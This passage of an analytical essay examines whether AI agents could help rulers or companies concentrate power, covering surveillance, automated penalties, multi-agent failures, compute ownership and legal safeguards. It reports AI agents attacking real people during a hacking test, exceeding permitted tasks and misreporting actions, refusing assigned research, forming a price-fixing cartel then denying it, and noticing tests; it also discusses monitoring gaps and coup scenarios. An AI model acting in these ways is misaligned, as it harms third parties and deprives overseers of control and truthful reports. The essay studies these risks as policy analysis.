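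This objection is much weaker when the aim is to identify opponents. Someone who goes to a banned demonstration has already revealed a view, and facial recognition can identify them from their face alone. Records of who calls whom, or who travels where, are harder to falsify than opinions. Models can also learn from people who are less afraid to speak, since Yang found that material from freer countries made AI better at censoring. A ruler who wants only obedience may even benefit when people hide their views, because hiding them makes it harder to find allies.

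Concealment does more damage when a government wants to know how popular it is, or which policy is making people angry. The Stasi had files on millions of people, yet the East German government collapsed within weeks in 1989. Xu's theory assumes that digital surveillance identifies rulers' real opponents, but Yang's results suggest that repression makes some of that information unreliable. Xu found that arrests rose, but this does not settle the question, because police can arrest more people without arresting more real opponents.

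### How much punishment is automatic

Enforcement is easiest to automate when the state or an employer already controls something a person needs, such as money, work or a ticket. Speed cameras have generated fines for decades. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government compared tax records with welfare payments and automatically demanded money from people it thought it had overpaid. A judge later found it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. By mid-2019, Chinese booking systems had blocked people on official blacklists, many of whom had ignored court judgments, from buying about 27 million air tickets.

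Employers can also use software to punish workers. Some software cancels the shifts of workers with low scores, according to the Joint Research Centre. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had blocked drivers from its app through largely automated decisions, and that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them.

Such penalties often still depend on people to apply them. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 people red to stop bank customers from protesting about their frozen savings. The red codes kept these people off trains and out of public buildings without any arrests. The measure worked because the codes were checked by guards at stations and doorways, who did not need to know why a code was red. It also caused such an outcry that the authorities punished the officials responsible.

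Courts and prisons are further from automation. Chinese courts use software to find similar cases and help draft documents, but in 2022 the country's highest court ruled that AI must not make decisions in place of judges. A government that does not care about fairness could skip trials and save the cost of judges with or without AI.

Automation would matter most to a ruler in the use of physical force, and it is more advanced in weapons than in policing. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person has picked, so the attack can succeed even if jamming cuts the radio link.

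In early 2026, the US defence department and Anthropic publicly disagreed over how far weapons should go beyond this. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human involvement, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. Officials replied that the department had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier set the limits. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

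Policing a city is harder for a machine than hitting a vehicle. An arrest requires getting into a building, identifying the right person, and holding and moving them without killing them, often while neighbours watch. No government is known to do this with machines. A government that could read every message for a few million dollars a year would still have to send officers to make arrests, and those officers could refuse.

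## Whether AI agents obey and work together

Police officers can refuse an order because they have aims and consciences of their own. Replacing them with AI agents would solve this problem for a leader only if the agents did what the leader wanted and could coordinate their work. Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents do not always do either.

### What an agent is trying to do

An employment contract leaves out most of what a good employee does. A company that tells its new buyer to cut packaging costs does not add a rule against stealing cardboard from a rival. Hadfield and Koh compare a developer's training goal to an incomplete contract, and point out that people fill the gaps in contracts with shared norms. AI agents have learned a lot about norms from human writing, but it is hard to predict whether they will follow those norms in an unfamiliar situation, because training produces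 hundreds of billions of numbers and nobody can simply read an agent's aims from them.

Hadfield and Koh cite researchers who trained a language model to put security holes into computer code. The model then gave alarming advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a user with marriage trouble hire an assassin. A company that retrained its agents for one task might therefore change how they behave in others.

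AI agents change the agency problem. An employer knows roughly what human staff want, such as money, free time and promotion, and can design pay and checks accordingly. Hadfield and Koh think developers may be able to train AI agents not to shirk. But an employer who doesn't know an agent's goals doesn't know what to check for, and a very fast or capable agent may cheat in ways that no person can detect.

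Using copies of one AI system adds another risk, because they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose an unusual kind of loan application reaches all 1,000 branches of a bank on the same day, and each loan officer has a 2 percent chance of misjudging it. If the officers' mistakes are independent, about 20 branches make a bad loan. If AI copies with the same error rate and identical reasoning decide instead, there is a 98 percent chance that every branch gets it right and a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 get it wrong. The average number of bad loans is the same, but the bank can survive 20 more easily than 1,000.

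Hadfield and Koh warn that mistakes shared by copies of an AI system do not cancel out, either within a firm or between firms that use the same system. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which cut the value of American shares by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. Human loan officers also share some mistakes, because they learn from the same manuals. A mistake shared by AI copies is easier to fix, since a company that finds it in one copy can correct them all.

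### Agents that went too far

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents a hacking challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI left the agents' internet access on, and in 10 of the 122 runs an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 79 that used other models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

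AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Researchers at AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Stating in the summary that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

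The model often concluded, on poor grounds, that the target was part of the simulation, but it never wrongly concluded that a target was real. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning". A model that was merely confused would presumably have made both kinds of mistake. Employers may therefore learn little about what agents will do by asking them what they think is right.

The incident is weaker evidence about the agents that companies normally use, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and Mythos 5 is open only to selected organisations. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic replayed the run from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, against 0 to 13 percent for three other models. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found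 similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Four earlier incidents involving Anthropic's models had a different cause. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. To look for other cases, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million records it flagged. At ten minutes each, about 770 people would have needed a year to read them. Anthropic found no other cases as serious, but that conclusion rests partly on one version of Claude judging the conduct of others, and mistakes that the versions share would matter most in this kind of review.

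Monitoring of AI agents has also had gaps. Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, calls these gaps the common failure in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI is building real-time monitoring into its future tests and has searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

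In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the following month. Tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Astra tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. But it had become less likely to give up when a task got hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

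The theories of shirking assume that a supervisor only has to find out whether somebody is working. With an agent like Astra, the supervisor has to find out how it is doing the work, and cannot rely on the agent's own report. Trip recorders solved a similar problem for American trucking companies because drivers could not easily rewrite the log. An employer of AI agents would need records that the agents cannot alter, and some way to review them.

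Agents can also do less than they are asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which varied the purpose of the research, how freely the model could act and whether it faced replacement. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, but some models often refused to do the work. Such refusals would be a nuisance to a company, but they also mean that a leader cannot assume AI staff will carry out every order.

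### Why groups of agents fail

AI agents that obey instructions still have to work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues studied records of groups of agents built on large language models (LLMs). Their collection grew to 1,642 records from seven software frameworks, and they sorted the failures into 14 types, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). In an earlier count of about 200 records, cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 42 percent of failures came from how people had specified the task or the system, 37 percent from agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and 21 percent from poor checking of the result.

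Most of these are ordinary coordination problems that could arise among agents with no aims of their own. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better ways of directing the group were not enough to solve them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues, who did not expect better models to be enough either, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly designed.

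Agents that work for different principals can fail in additional ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares Cemri's list of failures with those of agents that each hold private information. Some failures on the list disappear, such as a group losing its shared conversation history, but new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the skill it needs. This counts against the idea that firms will replace departments with networks of outside agents, although managers inside a firm also overlook their colleagues' skills.

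An error can also travel from one agent to the next, much as an order loses force in Williamson's model of hierarchy. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used this to predict how errors would spread through a group. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual spread, against 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. If this works outside the laboratory, a company could find the agents that amplify mistakes and check those instead of every agent.

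### How many agents are worth having

Adding agents can greatly improve or worsen performance, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared groups of agents with single agents in 260 configurations. Groups performed up to 81 percent better on financial analysis that they could split into parts, but up to 70 percent worse on planning in which each step depends on the one before.

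Adding copies to a group often stops improving its performance while the group is still small. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose with the number of agents, reached a peak and then fell. The amount of text the agents had to process grew with the square of their number, so a group of eight processed about 16 times as much as a group of two. Dai hoped copies would avoid this pairwise friction, but it arose without any conflict of interest. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a group of five did better than a group of seven, probably because later agents tended to accept how earlier ones had framed the problem. That paper recommends telling the agents that check the work to look for faults rather than to cooperate.

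Shared mistakes explain part of the limit. Suppose the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they are identical. By a standard formula, averaging the answers of N agents is then only as good as averaging

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Agents | Worth, if ρ is 0 | Worth, if ρ is 0.05 | Worth, if ρ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
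| 100 | 100 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 5.0 |

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating, from a small pilot, how many agents contribute independent evidence and whether that number has a ceiling, as it does in the table when ρ is above 0. The title refers to the French engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on a rope as their team grows.

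Agents that differ make fewer of the same mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven tests. Some of the models it tested were small and are now old, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer models, but the reason for the advantage should still apply. This weakens the argument that a company could grow without limit by staffing itself with copies that share one aim, because the sameness that would let the copies trust one another also makes them poor at catching one another's errors.

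### Teams that behaved worse than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. Each task drew on a case in which an American regulator had accused a company of breaking the law. In one, they proposed ways for a regional bank to increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory loans. In two other tasks, the agents wrote software, one program to recommend news articles and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

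With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. The ethics score for proposals measured how well they followed the principles that Anthropic trains its models on. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams 0.38. Single agents refused the task more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

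The agents' messages suggest an explanation. When a manager agent divided up a task, each of the other agents saw only a small part of it, and limits that the manager had not written down tended to disappear. An agent working on financial projections did not consider who might get hurt. In the news task, most single agents added filters against misinformation, while most teams left them out. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents.

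These teams of agents pursued the client's goal of profit but did not follow the developer's intention that they behave decently. The agents reviewing the work didn't correct this. One reviewer that had written a more balanced program itself still approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation.

The researchers tested 90 teams of three to 16 agents, and how the teams were organised made little difference. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was unchanged in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even alone. Better models may solve the problem, but a company could not safely predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent.

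### Ten thousand agents and a checkable answer

The largest success so far involved far more agents than these small groups. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even with a hint about the method, the agents had to produce a complete proof that a computer could check. If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, as much as 440 people work in a year.

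This shows that very large groups of agents can be useful, but most of an organisation's work is harder to specify and check than a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute had published an exact statement of what would count as a solution, so the agents did not have to guess what was wanted. A computer can also check each proof, so failed attempts wasted only computing time.

If 10,000 agents work independently on a proof, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the key step, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63 percent, and one is enough. If 10,000 agents each handle a different hospital's drug orders, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one fatal mistake is also about 63 percent. Using many unreliable agents therefore makes success more likely in the search and a fatal mistake more likely in the hospitals, unless somebody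 can check the drug orders as easily as a proof.

A computer can check some of an organisation's work, such as whether software passes its tests, how long a delivery route is, and whether accounts balance. A leader could probably give such work to a very large group of agents now. But a check covers only what it measures. In the sepsis task, a computer could calculate exactly what each treatment policy cost. Most of the cheapest policies came from teams, and a hospital that looked only at cost would have chosen the cheapest policies even though they missed the most cases.

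### A shop run by Claude

Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, comes closer to ordinary management. In the first round, in 2025, the shop sold metal cubes to Anthropic's staff at a loss, and staff talked Claude into giving them discounts. In December 2025 Anthropic repeated the experiment in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, with one agent running the shop and another acting as its chief executive. The shop started with $1,000 and the agents drove it into financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Journalists persuaded the agent running the shop to give away all the stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

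The shopkeeper was too obliging to people it did not work for, and an AI chief executive did not prevent this. A leader does not control an organisation whose staff will do what any persuasive stranger asks, even if the staff have no aims of their own.

By February 2026, later models had become much better at making money, at least in simulation. Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, gave models $500 to run a simulated vending machine business with unreliable suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 on average, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse because it trusted its suppliers too much, and once paid a company that had gone out of business.

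When Andon Labs made the models compete, Claude organised a price-fixing cartel and sent its rivals to expensive suppliers, which it later denied. The models had been told to maximise profits at all costs, so Claude was following its instructions literally. But a real owner who gave that instruction would probably not want to break competition law, and would be liable if an agent did. The main danger in the newsroom was that an agent would give away the owner's money, whereas in the simulation it was that an agent could make money illegally. Illegal earnings are harder to spot in the accounts than losses because they raise profits.

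### What unreliable agents mean for companies and rulers

If agents stay this unreliable, a company staffed by copies will have to pay for a lot of monitoring. Using several different models could reduce shared mistakes, but the company would lose some of the trust and easy communication that Dai and Patel expected between copies. Other AI systems would do much of the monitoring cheaply, so the company might still grow far larger than companies can today.

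Unreliable reports also weaken the case for moving decisions to headquarters. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, that case depends on how many units' information headquarters can process. If agents misreport what they have done, it depends instead on how many units' reports headquarters can verify. A headquarters that can verify reports from only two of its ten cafés is then no better placed to make decisions for the chain than one that can process information from only two.

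Buying from many small suppliers would spread the risk only if the suppliers used different models, because independent firms that all rely on one model could make the same mistake at the same time.

This evidence most supports the view that human managers will keep some decisions, though perhaps only for a while. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong of who should have the last word on a decision with a known right answer. Each person or machine in a chain may correct an error or introduce one, and the last word should go to whoever has the highest ratio of the chance of correcting an error to the chance of introducing one. Suppose an AI system corrects 60 percent of errors and spoils 3 percent of sound decisions, a ratio of 20, while a human manager corrects 40 percent and spoils 1 percent, a ratio of 40. If a fifth of decisions start out wrong, 7.1 percent end up wrong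 when the manager decides last and 7.7 percent when the AI does. If the AI came to spoil only 0.5 percent, its ratio would be 120, and giving the manager the last word would lead to more mistakes than giving it to the AI.

Unreliable agents might deter someone planning to seize power, since a failed coup usually ends in prison or worse and the planner could not safely rehearse one. Tests of the agents might also mislead the planner, since AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. The planner would benefit, however, if the systems tended to fail together. Suppose a coup needs AI systems in six institutions to obey, and each has a 95 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all six obey is about 74 percent if they are independent, but 95 percent if they are copies that always behave alike.

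Refusals by AI agents may also protect people less than refusals by civil servants did in Berlin in 1920. The teams that Shen and colleagues studied worked around the agents that objected. A regime that wanted to round up its opponents could also divide the job so that one agent compiled addresses, another booked vehicles and another drafted letters, and none would have an obvious reason to refuse. Agents trained to ask what the whole job was for would be harder to use this way, but a ruler who controlled their training could leave out that lesson.

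A ruler who went ahead with AI agents might win power and then find it hard to use. Even if the agents had no secret loyalty to someone else, they could exceed their orders and give false accounts of their work, leaving the ruler to sign decisions without knowing what was being done. The ruler could dismiss an untrustworthy minister, but might not know which of a million agents to switch off, or how to run the state without them. Competition with other countries could also weaken the ruler's control, through what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

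## Whether rivals, courts and voters could respond in time

A leader with a million obedient AI agents gains little power over people whose agents are just as good. Easier control concentrates power only if a few people get it well before everyone else and rivals, courts and voters cannot react in the meantime.

### Who has the best models

Anyone with enough computers can run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, which people can use only through a company's service, by an average of four months since January. The lag had been about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so open models have stayed a few months behind.

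The lag is longer for some skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. It matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks, and one about seven months older on a simulated attack on a company's network. Models released in most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and four to six on public tests. Models may do better on public tests because their training data included similar questions, in which case the longer figure is the better guide.

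All these lags are measured against models that companies have already released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that sources at OpenAI and Anthropic said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and open-weight developers take another six months to match it, anyone relying on open models is nine months behind the company's own staff.

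This hidden part of the lag may grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that releasing a model slows research because it takes a lot of work, such as building safeguards, training the model for ordinary office tasks and dealing with lawyers. New models may also become unpopular once they start to replace office workers. A company racing to build a much better model might therefore keep its best one to itself. Some employees told Mills that future models should stay internal because they are too dangerous to release, which would also keep everyone else from using them.

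### What falling prices spread

Older abilities, by contrast, are spreading very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science, and under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall about 75-fold a year at first and about fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A company using AI also pays for retries and for people to check the results, and those costs may not fall as fast.

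Cheap AI models help anyone whose task needs only a limited amount of AI. Once a local newspaper can afford enough to read every contract its council signs, it does not matter how much AI the council has. But cheap models also help a small-time autocrat who wants to read everybody's messages, because that task is limited too.

In a contest, the ratio between the two sides' AI resources matters more than how much either side can buy. If a government spends £10 billion on AI and its opponents spend £10 million, a 13-fold fall in price lets both sides buy 13 times as much, and the government still has a thousand times more. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) made a related point about companies in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He considered open models less of a threat to leading developers than they appear, because those developers' newer models are also cheaper to run at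 any given level of performance.

### Who owns the computers

Someone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing power the leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

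| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. A university with 1,000 such chips could run the same model as OpenAI, but OpenAI could run about 1,700 times as many copies. Open models therefore give outsiders a skilled AI workforce, but a much smaller one.

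The companies that own most of the chips often don't build the leading models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. This is a modest safeguard, because an AI company that tried to seize power would depend on another company to keep its computers running. But the owner would have to notice in time and be willing to lose a very large customer. Both AI companies have reportedly considered owning more of their computers, which would weaken the safeguard.

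### How automated research could widen a lead

Today's leading companies are a few months apart. Whether that gap could become the overwhelming lead that Cotra fears depends on how hard each further improvement is to find.

Suppose AI agents do all of a company's research, and each doubling of their efficiency lets the company run twice as many on the same computers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, twice as many agents finish it in three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, they need 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. The table compares two companies that each need four months for the first doubling, one of which starts three months before the other.

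| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage if each doubling takes 1.5 times the work | Leader's advantage if each takes 3 times the work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 3.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 15 | 28 times | 1.3 times |

The leader stays three months ahead in both cases. In one, that lead becomes overwhelming within about a year, and in the other the rival nearly catches up. The first case cannot continue for long, because the formula gives infinite efficiency after 16 months. Something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, would slow the leader before then. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had dominated recent progress, but that computing power was still perhaps the most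 important resource for AI research. If so, better software alone would not remove the advantage of the companies with the most chips.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this could matter. The AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published the same month, gave about a 20 percent chance that a feedback loop in AI research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

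These forecasts answer slightly different questions, but the gap between them matters a great deal for voters. Americans next elect a president in November 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will probably be able to replace the best AI researchers before then. If full automation arrives in 2040, which Erdil thinks is about as likely as not, Americans will have voted in three presidential elections first.

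### How long the existing checks take

Elections and lawsuits were designed for slower changes. 80,000 Hours warns that very fast progress could leave elections with little influence, because so much would happen between them. Competition cases can take longer than the time between elections.

| Check | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Election of the US House of Representatives | Every 2 years |
| Election of a US president | Every 4 years |
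| US government's case against Google over internet search | Almost 5 years from lawsuit to remedies, before appeals |
| US Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta | Almost 5 years from lawsuit to judgment |
| European Union's case against Google over shopping searches | Almost 14 years from opening the inquiry to the final appeal |

The two American cases show that a market can change while a court considers it. In September 2025 a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with its search engine. Two months later another judge ruled for Meta, because the government had to show that the company was a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and by then it had strong competitors such as TikTok. In both cases new competition weakened the argument for court action. If automated research let one company pull ahead, competition might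 instead weaken before a court could rule.

Competition law also does little to restrain a company that becomes better than everyone else. In the United States a monopoly is lawful if the company won it with a better product, so a developer that got ahead by automating its own research might not break competition law. The law is stricter about mergers, where large companies usually have to notify the authorities and wait before they can complete a deal. That rule works faster partly because delay hurts the company, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the company usually carries on as before until it loses.

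Checks can also work within hours when an abuse is obvious. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late one evening and sent soldiers to parliament. Enough members got in to vote against it about two and a half hours later, and the constitutional court removed Yoon the following April. It helped that some soldiers and commanders were reluctant to use force, whereas machines that obeyed the president might not have hesitated. A company that gradually pulled ahead with an unreleased model would create a different problem, because no single event would show everyone that they had to act.

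### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) showed that a regulator can at least start quickly. It began an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations that summer, and by mid-October it had confirmed sending Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

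The FTC did not need a new law to open this inquiry, because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, so the threat is real. But consumer protection law deals mainly with how a company treats its customers, and a company that secretly kept its strongest model for itself might not have deceived any of them. The inquiry also tests how quickly the FTC can ask questions, but it may take years to show whether the FTC can make a company change what it does.

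### Rivalry between states

Other countries are the check on a government's power most likely to survive if it stops obeying its own courts. Rivalry has also spread access to AI, since Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have published some of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone who distrusts American companies can use instead.

But China has much less computing power. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The United States is trying to keep that advantage. Since November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including those in other countries. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese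 developer of open models, expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all access to these data centres. Controls that slow a rival state could therefore also slow the supply of open models to everyone else.

If one country did pull ahead, the others would have more time to respond to its economic growth than to a breakthrough in hacking or weapons. 80,000 Hours describes how a country or company that kept growing faster than the rest of the world could eventually own almost everything. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 30 percent a year while the rest grew at 3 percent, it would produce half of world output after about five years and 99 percent after about 24. Other countries could use that time to form alliances or copy its technology. After a breakthrough in hacking or weapons, they might have only months.

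Rivalry between countries protects them from one another but does little to protect their own citizens. It can even leave citizens worse off, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to exempt its AI companies from rules that would slow them down.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Several proposed safeguards would work without waiting for a court. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, should be loyal to whoever they act for but refuse orders to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent in a ministry would draft the minister's speeches and manage the budget but would refuse to falsify an election result. In a state with few human officials, such agents would play a role similar to that of the civil servants who ignored Kapp.

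Older schemes for building laws into machines required programmers to translate the laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so developers could train them on a much wider range of rules.

The safeguard depends on who makes the law and who interprets it. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet pass laws by itself. An AI system that obeyed whatever law was officially in force would then have obeyed the cabinet. One trained to protect the constitution might have objected that Hitler's government had arrested or intimidated the opposition before the vote, but its developers would have had to teach it to make such judgements, which would have given it some political power of its own.

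Training may also fail. Tests of Mythos 5 suggest that a model could know the law and still break it. Somebody who secretly trained a system to be loyal to them could also train it to pass legal tests. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends inspecting models for secret loyalties and tightening security at AI companies, so that nobody can tamper with a model unnoticed.

### Approval by several parties

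Another safeguard is to require several people to approve the most dangerous uses of AI, such as changing the instructions of a military system. Suppose five officials each hold a key and any three can approve a change. If each has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot, independently of the others, the chance that at least three join is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single keyholder.

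If a president appoints all five keyholders for their loyalty, they may all collude, and the chance rises back towards 10 percent. The keyholders also need advice they can trust. If they all rely on the same AI system to explain what a change would do, whoever controls that system may effectively hold all five keys. The keys protect only the computers that check them, so someone who stole a copy of the model could run it on other computers.

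80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI with several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors, when it is too dangerous to release to everyone. It also suggests writing contracts between governments and AI companies so that neither side gains too much influence, and building data centres in democracies other than the United States. These measures would make the parties that control advanced AI more independent of one another, which matters more than increasing their number.

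### Releasing the best models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up. One might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Other proposals would let the government block unsafe models and place independent evaluators with employee-like access inside companies.

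Anthropic adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which the mathematician Olle Häggström called inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed for the sake of argument that reaching a dangerous level of ability would take six more generations of models. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, and waits of 90 days at most 540, or about a year and a half. Even the longer delay is shorter than a two-year term of the US House of Representatives.

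Patel would also require the model to be on public sale throughout the 90 days. This would limit how far a company's private models could get ahead of its public ones, and give voters and governments a chance to see what a model can do before it builds its successor. Patel answers the objection that the best models are too dangerous to release by arguing that if a company cannot trust its monitoring to stop a customer from making a weapon, it should not trust the same monitoring while the model builds a more capable one.

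But Patel would allow the public version to refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. Domestic rivals could not use it for that either, so the rule would spread the benefits of AI but do less to close a lead in research. Evaluators like those in Amodei's proposal would also have to check that a company was not secretly using the model for research during the wait.

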